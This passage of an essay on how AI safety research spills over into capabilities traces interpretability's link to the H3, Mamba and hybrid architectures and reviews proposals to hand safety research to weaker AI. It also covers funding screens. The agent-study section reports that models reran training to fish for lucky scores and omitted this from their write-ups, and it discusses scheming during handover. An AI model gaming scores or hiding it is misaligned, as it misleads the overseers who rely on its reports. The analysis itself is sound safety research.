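| Watch for sudden changes during training | Safety teams and developers | Fairly easily |
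| Test whether a cheaper design can do what attention does | Researchers who design models | Very easily, with tiny models and short sequences |

The last row is much easier to write now than it would have been then. But many researchers were already looking for a more efficient replacement for attention, and Olsson and colleagues had shown that changing a model's design could change when in-context learning appeared.

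### H3 and Hyena

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every other. A text of n tokens takes about n² comparisons, so a text twice as long costs four times as much. A state space model instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each token:

**new memory = A × old memory + B × current token**

**output = C × new memory + D × current token**

A, B, C and D are tables of numbers that the model learns in training. As long as they stay the same from one token to the next, the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, can process a text of n tokens in about n log n steps. That is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million for 1,000 tokens, and about 20 million instead of a trillion for a million tokens.

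State space models took little compute but wrote worse text than transformers. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tests that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning in Anthropic's work on induction heads. In the induction test, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by another "a", and should answer "2". They then designed a new layer, H3, to pass both tests.

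| Two-layer model | Induction test (%) | Associative recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

H3 combines a short-term memory of the last few tokens with a long-term memory. The model derives three signals from each token, which it calls the query, key and value:

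**output = query × long-term memory of (short-term memory of key × value)**

In the example, the short-term memory still contains "a" when the model reads "2", so the inner multiplication passes "2" into the long-term memory. The "2" stays there for the rest of the sequence, and when "a" appears again, the outer multiplication passes it to the output. An induction head also starts by recording which token came before, so the two share part of their mechanism as well as a test.

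H3 did well on ordinary text too. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, S4D scored 24.9, Gated State Spaces 24.0, H3 21.0 and a transformer 20.6. A hybrid with two attention layers and H3 in the rest beat the transformer with a score of 19.6. A larger hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

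Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They credited interpretability research for the tests that guided their design, and they increased the tests' difficulty to see how quickly each design failed. This is the long-text project that Guest and colleagues cite as an accidental benefit of interpretability. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less computation. It was twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast at 64,000. The n log n formula alone would suggest a speedup of about 4,000 times at that length, but each step of Hyena's calculation runs less efficiently on real chips.

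#### What people made of them in 2023

The forum post that drew attention to H3 in 2023 described it as a real example of a danger that had until then seemed mostly theoretical. But its writer doubted that H3 and Hyena would bring advanced AI much closer, and thought such designs were unlikely to become the state of the art. Chan was more sceptical. Other teams had credited interpretability for improvements before, but as far as Chan knew, none had contributed to a leading model or still helped as models got larger.

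One commenter concluded that safety researchers should choose narrower targets than Anthropic, which had explored transformers in general. The commenter thought such broad research mostly turns up capability improvements because they are easier to find than alignment methods. The commenter preferred work on activation additions, which change a model's behaviour by adding to its internal signals while it runs. That work began as an attempt to understand what a model values and led to a new way to steer one.

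Chan objected that people who explore models in general are trying to understand them thoroughly, so it is unfair to judge them by how many specific problems they have solved. Another commenter pointed out that targeted research can't help with problems nobody has noticed yet. The evidence for the claim is also thin, mostly a comparison of two lines of research. RLHF is a strong counterexample, because it had a clear target that companies shared. A narrow project probably spills over less only if companies don't much care about its target.

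### What H3 led to

A year after H3, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) called H3 the basis of the best-known state space designs. Dao had worked on both H3 and Hyena. Mamba combined H3's main block with another standard component and changed how the memory works.

In earlier state space models, A and B were the same for every token, so the model couldn't choose to remember a name and ignore an "um". Gu and Dao let the update depend on the current token. In the simplest case:

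**new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × current token**

The model calculates g from the token. If g is close to 0, the model ignores the token, and if g is close to 1, it replaces its memory with the token. Older recurrent networks had long used gates like this, and Gu and Dao's main technical achievement was making them run fast on modern chips.

Gu and Dao tested the new memory on selective copying, where a model has to remember certain tokens scattered among irrelevant ones. H3 got 57.0% right, and the same design with the new memory got 99.7%. H3 had scored 100% on the induction test with sequences of 30 tokens, so passing that test hadn't shown that its memory was good enough. Gu and Dao also used a longer induction test. Mamba learned it on sequences of 256 tokens and then solved it perfectly on sequences of a million, while no other design they tried worked beyond twice the training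 length. One of the two tests behind Mamba therefore came from interpretability, and the other was adapted from a 2016 copying task.

Some very large models now use Mamba or its relatives, usually alongside attention. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites three Mamba-transformer hybrids that the chipmaker Nvidia released in 2025, and *HydraHead* (2026) cites a fourth, Nemotron 3 Super, from 2026. Research on the design also continues. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports matching the perplexity of its predecessor, Mamba-2, with a memory half the size.

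Another branch runs through Gated DeltaNet, which improved on Mamba-2, as the reference list of Nvidia's *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) records. It changes how the model stores a new value:

**correction = strength × (new value − value the memory already gives)**

Suppose the memory returns 3 for some key and the new value is 5. Older methods would add 5 and get 8. Gated DeltaNet adds only the difference, so when it writes at full strength, the memory now returns 5. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, three-quarters of the layers use Gated DeltaNet and the rest use full attention, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

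Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses a closely related mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention. According to its announcement, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) called it the world's largest open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of the earlier Kimi Linear.

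The 2023 forecast about designs of this type now looks wrong for open-weight models. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google knows whether it holds for their best models, because those companies don't publish the designs. A narrower version has been more accurate, since the large models described here all keep some full attention.

#### How much of this rests on interpretability

The link is real but gets weaker at each step:

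| Design | What it added | Link to induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | Recalling and comparing tokens | Strong, because the team designed it to pass the tests |
| Mamba | Choosing what to remember | Partial, through H3's design and one of two tests |
| Gated DeltaNet | Correcting what is already stored | Indirect, through Mamba-2 |
| Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 | Use in very large models | Distant |

Most of the ingredients came from elsewhere. By 2021, before Anthropic described induction heads, researchers had developed state space models and linear attention (an approximation of attention that takes less compute and also inspired H3). They applied the correction rule to linear attention the same year, also before Anthropic's description. Associative recall dates from 2016. If Anthropic had kept its paper private, Fu and colleagues could still have seen from associative recall that the older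 models fell short. But the induction test made the gap much more obvious. S4D was 14 points behind attention on recall and 64 points behind on induction.

The tests also didn't fully predict performance on real text. S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both tests but had a worse perplexity. H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces almost disappeared once the models contained some attention. Without attention, the gap in perplexity was 3 points, but Fu and colleagues found that a hybrid of Gated State Spaces and two attention layers scored 19.8, compared with 19.6 for the H3 hybrid. Large developers have mostly built hybrids, where a couple of attention layers may supply much of the recall that H3 was designed to add.

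Interpretability may have brought these designs forward by some months, but probably not by years. Their main benefit is that they need less computation on long texts, so Chan's doubt that interpretability had made any leading model more accurate still looks reasonable. But efficiency also counts as a general capability, and the designs have continued to work in much larger models. H3's largest hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

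The screen would have caught H3, which was one step from the induction-heads paper and appeared nine months after it, but could hardly have caught Kimi K3, which came more than four years later, after work by several research teams. Soares's network would have faced the same difficulty, because its members would have had to recognise the paper as dangerous before anyone had built anything with it.

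### Attention sinks and the wider record

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford researcher Christopher Potts says he thinks the field deserves more credit for improving models. He mentions H3 and several examples from outside the state space family. In 2013, two researchers found a leading image classifier by using a new way of attributing a network's outputs to its inputs. Studies of how transformers represent word order led to better methods, which helped models handle very long texts. Potts also credits research on attention sinks with many fundamental improvements.

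An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of a model's attention whether or not it is relevant. One explanation is that each head's attention has to add up to 100%. When no token is useful to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere, and the first token is always available. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a fix in which the model multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so the output can be reduced almost to zero when it isn't useful. In the example from *What Broke & Why*, the first token's share of attention falls from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qwen3.5 uses the gate in its full-attention layers, and Raschka's diagram of Kimi K3 also includes a gated form of attention.

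This is a closer link between analysis and a large recent model than the one from induction heads, but not all of the gains can be credited to the analysis. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* compares several kinds of gate and attributes their benefits mainly to two other properties. The gate lets a layer compute more complicated functions, and it filters out much of the layer's output depending on the input. That filtering makes the sink disappear.

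Potts also defines interpretability broadly, counting informal studies of how networks learn and behave even when they rely on intuition and trial and error. Engineers do much of that work just to build better models, and a screen for safety projects would never cover it. If interpretability includes only attempts to work out a network's internal computations, H3 and its descendants remain the clearest example.

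Potts thinks interpretability hasn't come close to making AI safer yet, though he expects it to help in the long run. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit inside the model. So the cases for accepting the spillover and for worrying about it both depend mostly on what interpretability might do later.

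Potts wants interpretability research to produce more concrete improvements to models and to diversify away from safety. In 2023, Nanda hoped instead for a field that gives people status for understanding models, not for improving them. If researchers follow Potts, interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far will be a poor guide to its future effect.

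## Advancing capabilities that help safety research most

Most screens count any gain in general capabilities against a project. A newer screen allows researchers to deliberately improve an ability if it would help safety research more than it would help other AI research. Its supporters expect AI systems to do most safety research before long. They worry that companies will give those systems abilities that speed up AI development well before the abilities that safety work depends on.

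### Handing safety research to weaker systems

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny make the most detailed case in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. They expect it to become increasingly hard to avoid relying on AI systems for safety research and strategic decisions. They would much rather have more time first, but if developers are in a rush, they think the best option is probably to hand over nearly all of this work early, while the AI taking it on is still fairly weak.

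A sympathetic forum user gave an example of why AI help under close human supervision might be too slow. If a rival company is three months from building something dangerous, and people would need 25 years to solve the relevant safety problems, AI systems would have to work 100 times faster than people. The user guessed that AI systems might work ten times faster if people still had to check their work.

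The main danger in handing safety research over to an AI system is scheming, in which the system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Greenblatt and Stastny think weaker systems are less likely to scheme, and easier to control if they do. They would therefore choose a system about as good at safety research as top human experts and no more capable than necessary, and have it work on aligning its successors.

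How weak the system can be depends on the last necessary skill it develops. Companies have good reason to train models to write code and run experiments, and they can check the results quickly. Greenblatt and Stastny expect other skills to lag, such as conceptual reasoning, foreseeing safety problems and making strategic decisions with little feedback.

Suppose a model has to score 70 on a test of conceptual reasoning before anyone can trust it with safety research. Today's model scores 40, and each new generation scores 10 points higher, so developers would have to build three more. If special training added 15 points, they could stop after two. They would then hand safety research over to a system with less of every other ability than the third generation would have, including the ability to reason in ways that people can't read.

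Greenblatt and Stastny admit that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". They see little point in making AI systems generally more useful, except perhaps very late, because that would clearly speed up AI progress.

The benefit also depends on what developers do with the extra skill. In the example, a company that trains until a fixed date would build all three generations anyway, and its final model would be better at conceptual reasoning and perhaps at scheming. The forum user listed this as one way the argument could fail, along with the possibility that companies never hand over. So the case is strongest if at least one leading company would stop early, and a funder has to judge how likely that is.

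### Strategy and "artificial wisdom"

Wei Dai has proposed making AI systems better at strategy. Such a system might realise that it is too dangerous for AI systems to keep designing more capable successors, and it might help people arrange a pause. But Wei Dai also warns that a misaligned system could use the same skill to take over.

Redwood houses a project that uses elicitation to improve models' conceptual reasoning, a more direct attempt to develop one of the skills on Greenblatt and Stastny's list.

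Forethought, a research organisation, applies the idea to government policy in a note about proposals for an international AI project. It considers the ability to do AI research the most worrying capability, because progress could become extremely fast once AI systems can do all of that research themselves. It proposes giving the project a monopoly on very large training runs that aim to automate machine-learning research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still build other kinds of advanced AI.

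Governments would also pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, through grants, prizes or promises to buy the finished product. The note's examples of this "artificial wisdom" include tools for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and finding agreements that benefit both sides. According to the note, somebody could still fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one, and the rules might miss some dangerous capabilities. A reader added that it would be hard to say exactly which models can "meaningfully" do AI research.

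Forethought and Redwood disagree about the ability to automate AI research. Forethought would restrict it. Greenblatt and Stastny need a system with this ability to align the next generation of models, though they expect companies to develop it without help. Both groups would encourage good judgement on questions where feedback is poor, so that ability has the strongest case for passing this screen.

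### The reply

A critic on the forum LessWrong gives the fullest reply, and doubts that anyone can advance these abilities separately. Today's models make poor AI researchers partly because they judge evidence badly, struggle with messy conceptual questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. They make poor safety researchers for much the same reasons, so a general fix would speed up both.

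*Anti-Slop Interventions?*, another, earlier forum post, describes the same overlap but draws a more optimistic conclusion. It assumes that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe through "slop", meaning poor-quality work, than through scheming. If so, capabilities and alignment researchers share an interest in reducing slop. But that shared interest is also a reason to expect work against slop to speed up capabilities.

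The critic accepts that philosophy looks more useful for alignment than for ordinary AI research, but doubts that a model could get much better at philosophy without getting better at messy reasoning in general. Training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated maths tests. Prompting models to think step by step, which looked harmless, contributed to reasoning models. Even if a technique improved only philosophy, somebody else could apply it to another skill, perhaps after hearing only a vague description. The critic would reconsider if shown narrow abilities that researchers had advanced in language models without a more general mechanism behind them.

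Faster AI progress also leaves less time for preparations that take months or years, such as campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new research agenda or developing technology to verify how others use computing power. Forethought would answer that forecasting and policy tools help decision-makers keep up. The critic expects AI companies to benefit more from AI help with lobbying, because they have the best models and the most computing power. The critic also expects that they probably wouldn't lobby for a pause.

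#### Skill or trust

The critic's other main objection is that a lack of research skill may not be what is delaying a safe handover. People would also have to trust the system, and current models still flatter users, lie and break the rules their developers set. The critic expects more capable models to gain research skill anyway, and would rather work on alignment directly.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model will be skilled enough when people need it, and an independent 30% chance that it will be trustworthy. The chance of both is 24%. Raising the chance of skill by ten percentage points brings the chance of both to 27%, while raising the chance of trustworthiness by the same amount brings it to 32%. If the two starting figures were swapped, improving skill would help more.

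By Greenblatt and Stastny's argument, a skill boost raises both figures, because it lets people hand over to a weaker model that is less likely to scheme. But they mostly assume that scheming is handled separately, so they don't show that the second figure would rise by much. One commenter worried that better conceptual reasoning would make AI agents more likely to examine their own goals and discover that these conflict with what their developers want.

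#### Is the work easy or hard?

The critic noticed a tension between two claims that some people make. They say improving conceptual reasoning is worthwhile because it is tractable and companies are neglecting it. But when someone raises capabilities externalities, they say outsiders can hardly affect progress, because companies have spent billions of dollars and have already found the easy improvements. If conceptual reasoning matters for both safety and capabilities research, an easy way to improve it would also advance capabilities easily.

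Supporters can avoid the contradiction by saying that companies have found the easy improvements only where they can score answers automatically. This is plausible. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that markets become efficient only when competition is heavy and well-informed people put in the effort, which leaves room for neglected ideas. But if companies have neglected an ability, they wouldn't have developed it soon, so any spillover from the project speeds up capabilities more. Supporters then have to show that the overlap between the two kinds of research is small.

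### What AI agents have done so far

Two studies from 2026 help test how far safety and capabilities research share bottlenecks. In the first, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods for ten alignment failures.

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier methods, proposed new ones and shared their results. Each method could train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored it on three to five safety benchmarks:

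**headroom closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)**

A model whose score rose from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across the benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the headroom for deception, compared with 20% for the human ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so the researchers'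 guidance doesn't seem to have added much.

The second study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tested capabilities research. The research group Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after Epoch adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

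| | Chen and colleagues | Owen and Bye |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a known failure in a small model | Invent a better training method |
| Starting point | A model with plenty of room to improve | A strong existing method |
| Human comparison | Ideas the researchers couldn't revise | A finished research project |
| Result | Agents ahead on all seven problems | At best 15% of the human gain, after adjusting for speed |

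The tasks differed in difficulty as well as in subject, so the results don't show that AI speeds up safety research first. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose models with a lot of room to improve, and the agents could succeed by combining known techniques, whereas Epoch asked for something new that would beat a strong method. The difference in computing power does make the contrast more striking, since 150 half-hour training runs take only 75 GPU-hours.

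Agents have also done well at capabilities research when it resembles the first task. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. It also raised a standard reinforcement-learning method's score from 48.0% to 69.4%. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. In a test by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents tried to make a training run as fast as possible. The best agents combined techniques similar to known ones but did not invent a fundamentally new one.

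These results support the critic's view that safety and capabilities research share bottlenecks. AI agents could already improve a measured score in both fields, but inventing a new method was much harder, and nothing suggests that safety research would be an exception.

They don't show that removing the bottleneck would help safety and capabilities research equally. If companies can make most of their progress by raising measured scores, agents will speed up capabilities research before they speed up the conceptual parts of safety research. Better conceptual reasoning would then help safety more. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because they expect some serious failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

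#### Whether people could trust the results

Both studies also offer evidence about whether the models can be trusted. Sol and Fable 5 each repeated nearly identical training runs until one got a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues caught, 26 were of this kind.

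Reviewers could catch these tricks because they had scores and logs to check. A misleading argument about whether a powerful model is safe would be much harder to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents could convince researchers that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. This backs the critic's worry about trust, but it also helps the supporters' case, since agents with better judgement might make fewer of these mistakes.

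In one experiment that looks more like a real handover, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. The best set brought the model to 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. So automated safety research can work on large models too, at least for failures that people already know how to test for.

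All of these findings may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Epoch had the same difficulty. Newer models did better on its task, but they had probably seen the human paper in training, so the improvement is weak evidence of an ability to invent. They still didn't match the paper's result, which suggests that carrying out an idea is also a bottleneck.

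### How to test whether an ability is differentially useful

Neither study made a model better at conceptual reasoning and then measured what happened to both kinds of research. An experiment could do this directly:

1. Improve the ability in one copy of a model and leave another copy unchanged.
2. Have both copies work on safety and capabilities projects of similar difficulty, including some without automatic scores.
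3. Ask experts to grade the work without telling them which copy produced it.
4. Compare how much the improvement speeds up each kind of research.

Even a completely general ability could help safety research more than capabilities research. Greenblatt and Stastny expect extra thinking to help the safety work they have in mind more than it helps capabilities research, which depends more on computing power. Suppose thinking takes 80% of the time on a safety project and 40% on a capabilities project, and the rest is spent running experiments. Halving the thinking time cuts the safety project to 60% of its original length and the capabilities project to 80%. Researchers then complete 67% more safety work per month and 25% more capabilities work.

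The ability easily passes this screen as it is usually described. But the test is stricter with Christiano's C, which weighs a month of faster capabilities against a month of faster safety research. The improvement does more good than harm only if C is below about 2.7 (67 ÷ 25), and Christiano used 10. If capabilities research accounts for only 30% of what brings advanced AI closer, as he also suggested, the 25% shrinks to 7.5% and the limit rises to about 8.9, still below 10. Helping safety more than capabilities is therefore too weak a test for anyone who thinks other preparations need time. Forethought's tools have an advantage because they might also speed up some of those preparations.

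The benefit that matters most to Greenblatt and Stastny is being able to hand over to a weaker model, which comparing speeds would not measure. To test for this benefit, researchers could train a small model to match a larger one at conceptual reasoning, then check whether the small model had also caught up in the abilities that make scheming more dangerous, such as reasoning without writing its thoughts down. If it had caught up in everything, the training would have been ordinary capabilities work.

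Grading open-ended research is the hardest step, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides a working example. Agents took on the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering, but the authors rejected both attempts. Two papers are far too few to compare different kinds of research.

For the safety half of a larger test, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest checking whether AI systems can reproduce or improve on unpublished conceptual research from AI alignment organisations such as MIRI. The capabilities half would need equally good unpublished work, much of which belongs to AI companies, and they have little reason to share it.

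## Checklists and funding rules that apply the screens

Researchers who screen their own projects in private can easily skip the awkward questions. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a form, the x-risk (existential risk) sheet, for researchers to fill in about a paper. A year later the US National Science Foundation (NSF) wrote a similar screen into the rules of a grant programme.

### The x-risk sheet

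The sheet has 15 questions. Eight are about how the work might make advanced AI safer, and the last leaves room for anything else. The other six deal with capabilities:

| Question | Answer | Closest screen |
|---|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | Written | Before-and-after measurement |
| How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | Written | Tracing later uses |
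| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study? | Tick box | Judging the research area |
| Does it help with anything on the list of general capabilities? | Tick box | Judging the research area |
| Do general intelligence or education predict how well people do it? | Tick box | Capabilities correlation |
| Does it improve safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities? | Tick box | Comparison with the trendline |

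A tick counts against the work, but Hendrycks and Mazeika set no limit on the number of ticks. They also warn that no single answer determines whether a paper reduces existential risk, so readers have to weigh the answers themselves.

The question about people is an early form of the capabilities correlation, and a team can answer it without testing any models. Better-educated people presumably believe fewer of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, so a team working on the benchmark should have ticked the box. Larger models did worse in early results, which would have made the tick look like a mistake, but the comparison with people proved the better guide in the long run.

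None of the six questions is about whether companies would want the result. An earlier question on the sheet is about nearly the reverse, whether the approach trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic value. Hendrycks and Mazeika included it because companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to use such a method unless regulations require it. Adversarial training gets a tick here because it reduces accuracy and takes more computing power. So a method can look bad on the sheet for making models either more or less capable.

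#### Filled-in examples

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for several published papers, including some of their own. One of theirs introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with moral labels on the player's actions, which lets researchers measure whether an agent behaves well. They argue that Jiminy Cricket helps safety more than capabilities because its games overlap with an existing collection, so capabilities researchers gained few new ones.

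They also admit to a small externality. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, they modified a software library to generate text more efficiently from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Efficiency is on the list of general capabilities, but they left that box empty, explaining that the change was a minor part of the project and that other tools already offered similar speedups.

That is a sensible judgement about a small piece of code. But Christiano's defence of RLHF also relies on the claim that others would have developed it anyway, and people still disagree about how long that would have taken. A researcher who wants to leave a box empty can usually make a similar argument.

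Another of their sheets covers Outlier Exposure, which improves anomaly detectors by training them on varied examples of unusual data. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that anomaly detection could one day improve active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples it learns from. They left the box for general capabilities empty because the two fields had shared little so far. In the same answer they mention a risk of misuse, which readers have to separate from the capabilities externality: totalitarian governments could use anomaly detectors to stay in power.

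They left the boxes for capabilities tasks and general capabilities empty for adversarial training, even though it was later used in language models, partly because that use wasn't in the paper they were assessing. On this reading, the tick boxes cover only what a paper itself does, and later uses belong in the written answers.

The 2017 RLHF paper would probably have received at least two ticks, since Atari games and simulated robots were standard tasks in capabilities research, and sequential decision-making is on the list. The induction-heads paper might have received none, because it explained existing models without improving them. Olsson and colleagues could have warned about designs like H3 in that paper's sheet only if they had thought of them while filling it in.

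Researchers also fill in the sheet for their own work, even though Hendrycks doesn't trust them to estimate their own ratio of safety to capabilities. Having to name a drawback should help a little, and publishing the answer lets others object. A funder could go further by asking someone outside the project to fill in a second copy, then discussing the differences with the team.

### The National Science Foundation's rule

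NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems with machine-learning components. NSF ran the programme with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and planned about nine awards a year of up to $1.5 million each. The programme excluded projects that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics" unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

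A forum post announcing the programme, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, described research with high capabilities externalities as "explicitly out of scope". A commenter thought this overstated the exclusion, and read NSF as ruling out only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent on standard measures. The wording might still allow research that improves a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it), or tools for understanding models, even if they help capabilities more than safety.

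The commenter is right. NSF's rule concerns where a safety gain comes from, whereas an externality is something else that the project causes. The trendline makes the difference easier to see. The share of a safety gain that general performance accounts for is roughly:

**share = slope × change in general performance ÷ change in safety**

If "primarily" means more than half, a project is out of scope when its share is above 50%. The invented methods below use the same slope as before, 0.5:

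| Invented method | Safety | General performance | Share | NSF's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on monitor | +4 | 0 | 0% | In scope |
| New training method | +10 | +8 | 40% | In scope |
| More training data | +4 | +8 | 100% | Out of scope |

The new training method and the extra data raise general performance by the same amount, but the rule excludes only the extra data. InstructGPT would also have been hard to exclude under this rule. It made things up less often than GPT-3, but its scores on standard tests had hardly risen.

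Other parts of the solicitation encouraged work that could have externalities. NSF wanted methods that would apply to state-of-the-art systems and asked applicants to consider scalability, which is on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of general capabilities. It suggested that some projects might need to interpret a model's internal logic and then change it directly to improve performance. But it excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, an area Hendrycks and Woodside considered mostly capabilities-neutral.

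Applicants had to write four sections describing the system's components, the rationale for their safety plan, the plan itself and how they would validate it. NSF returned proposals without review if any section was missing. But none of the sections had to cover the method's effect on general performance, so reviewers would often have had to guess at it. A funder could fix this by requiring a fifth section that names the tests of general performance the team will run and how large a gain would make the team reconsider publishing.

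NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards, slightly more than it had planned to spend in one year. The final deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the solicitation. The award total does not show how many proposals the rule kept out or how many researchers it discouraged from applying.

### Ranking projects by their ratio

Guest and colleagues advised public funders to prioritize projects that reduce large-scale risks a lot relative to how much more useful they make AI systems. Their main reason is that companies already pay for usefulness, so public money adds less there. They also cite the possible harm.

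Under this approach, a funder with more money funds projects further down the list. If a project's capabilities score also measures the usefulness it adds, the clean project (1, 0) ranks first, the large one (10, 1) second and the mixed one (5, 5) last. A foundation that can afford two projects would leave out the mixed one. A government with a bigger budget might fund all three, even though the mixed project does more harm than good if X is 2. Guest and colleagues accept that a big spender's best remaining option may have a fairly low ratio. A funder worried about acceleration would therefore also need a minimum standard, which requires choosing a value of X.

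Ranking by ratio can also go wrong for small funders. Someone who can afford only one project would choose a clean project over another with ten times as much safety benefit and one unit of capabilities.

Guest and colleagues recommend that funders ask how much each project would reduce the risks of accidents and misuse, how much it might increase them, and whether anyone could limit the increase. They also recommend consulting outside experts and formally red-teaming proposals, which means having people look for ways a project could backfire. They suggest sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. This lets a funder support a useful project despite a serious externality.

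Guest and colleagues' red team would look for dangers that a test of general performance can't detect. One is the "dangerous valley", where safety work makes a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. A project could do this without changing general capabilities. Their main remedies, such as licensing rules that let regulators block a release, are outside the funder's control.

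### How consistently reviewers could apply the rules

All these procedures rely on judgement, so two reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same project. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of research quality, provides some evidence of how large the differences might be. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

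Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher from one pair and a researcher from the other preferred the same proposal when comparing two for the same question. If they chose at random, they would agree 50% of the time.

| Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any level of confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, any level of confidence | 49% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
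| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion made no clear difference overall, but others were more likely to agree with researchers who were strongly confident afterwards. The 83% is a rough estimate because it comes from fewer than 20 pairs of proposals.

For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a confident and clear preference. They estimate that other experienced researchers would share that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, shared it 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance, and no other model they tested did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 scored 60% only at its maximum reasoning effort, and 48% at low effort.

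So a funder shouldn't leave these decisions to a model yet. Models show better judgement when they can run experiments and get a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power for experiments as the best human experts to reach the same results on open-ended AI research tasks.

The 77% also comes from unusually clear cases, and one researcher supplied about 40% of the preferences. Baig and colleagues dropped some pairs to stop a few proposals from dominating the benchmark, and dropping different pairs could have put the human figure anywhere from 70% to 82%. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Grant reviewers with more time might be more consistent.

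#### From research quality to externalities

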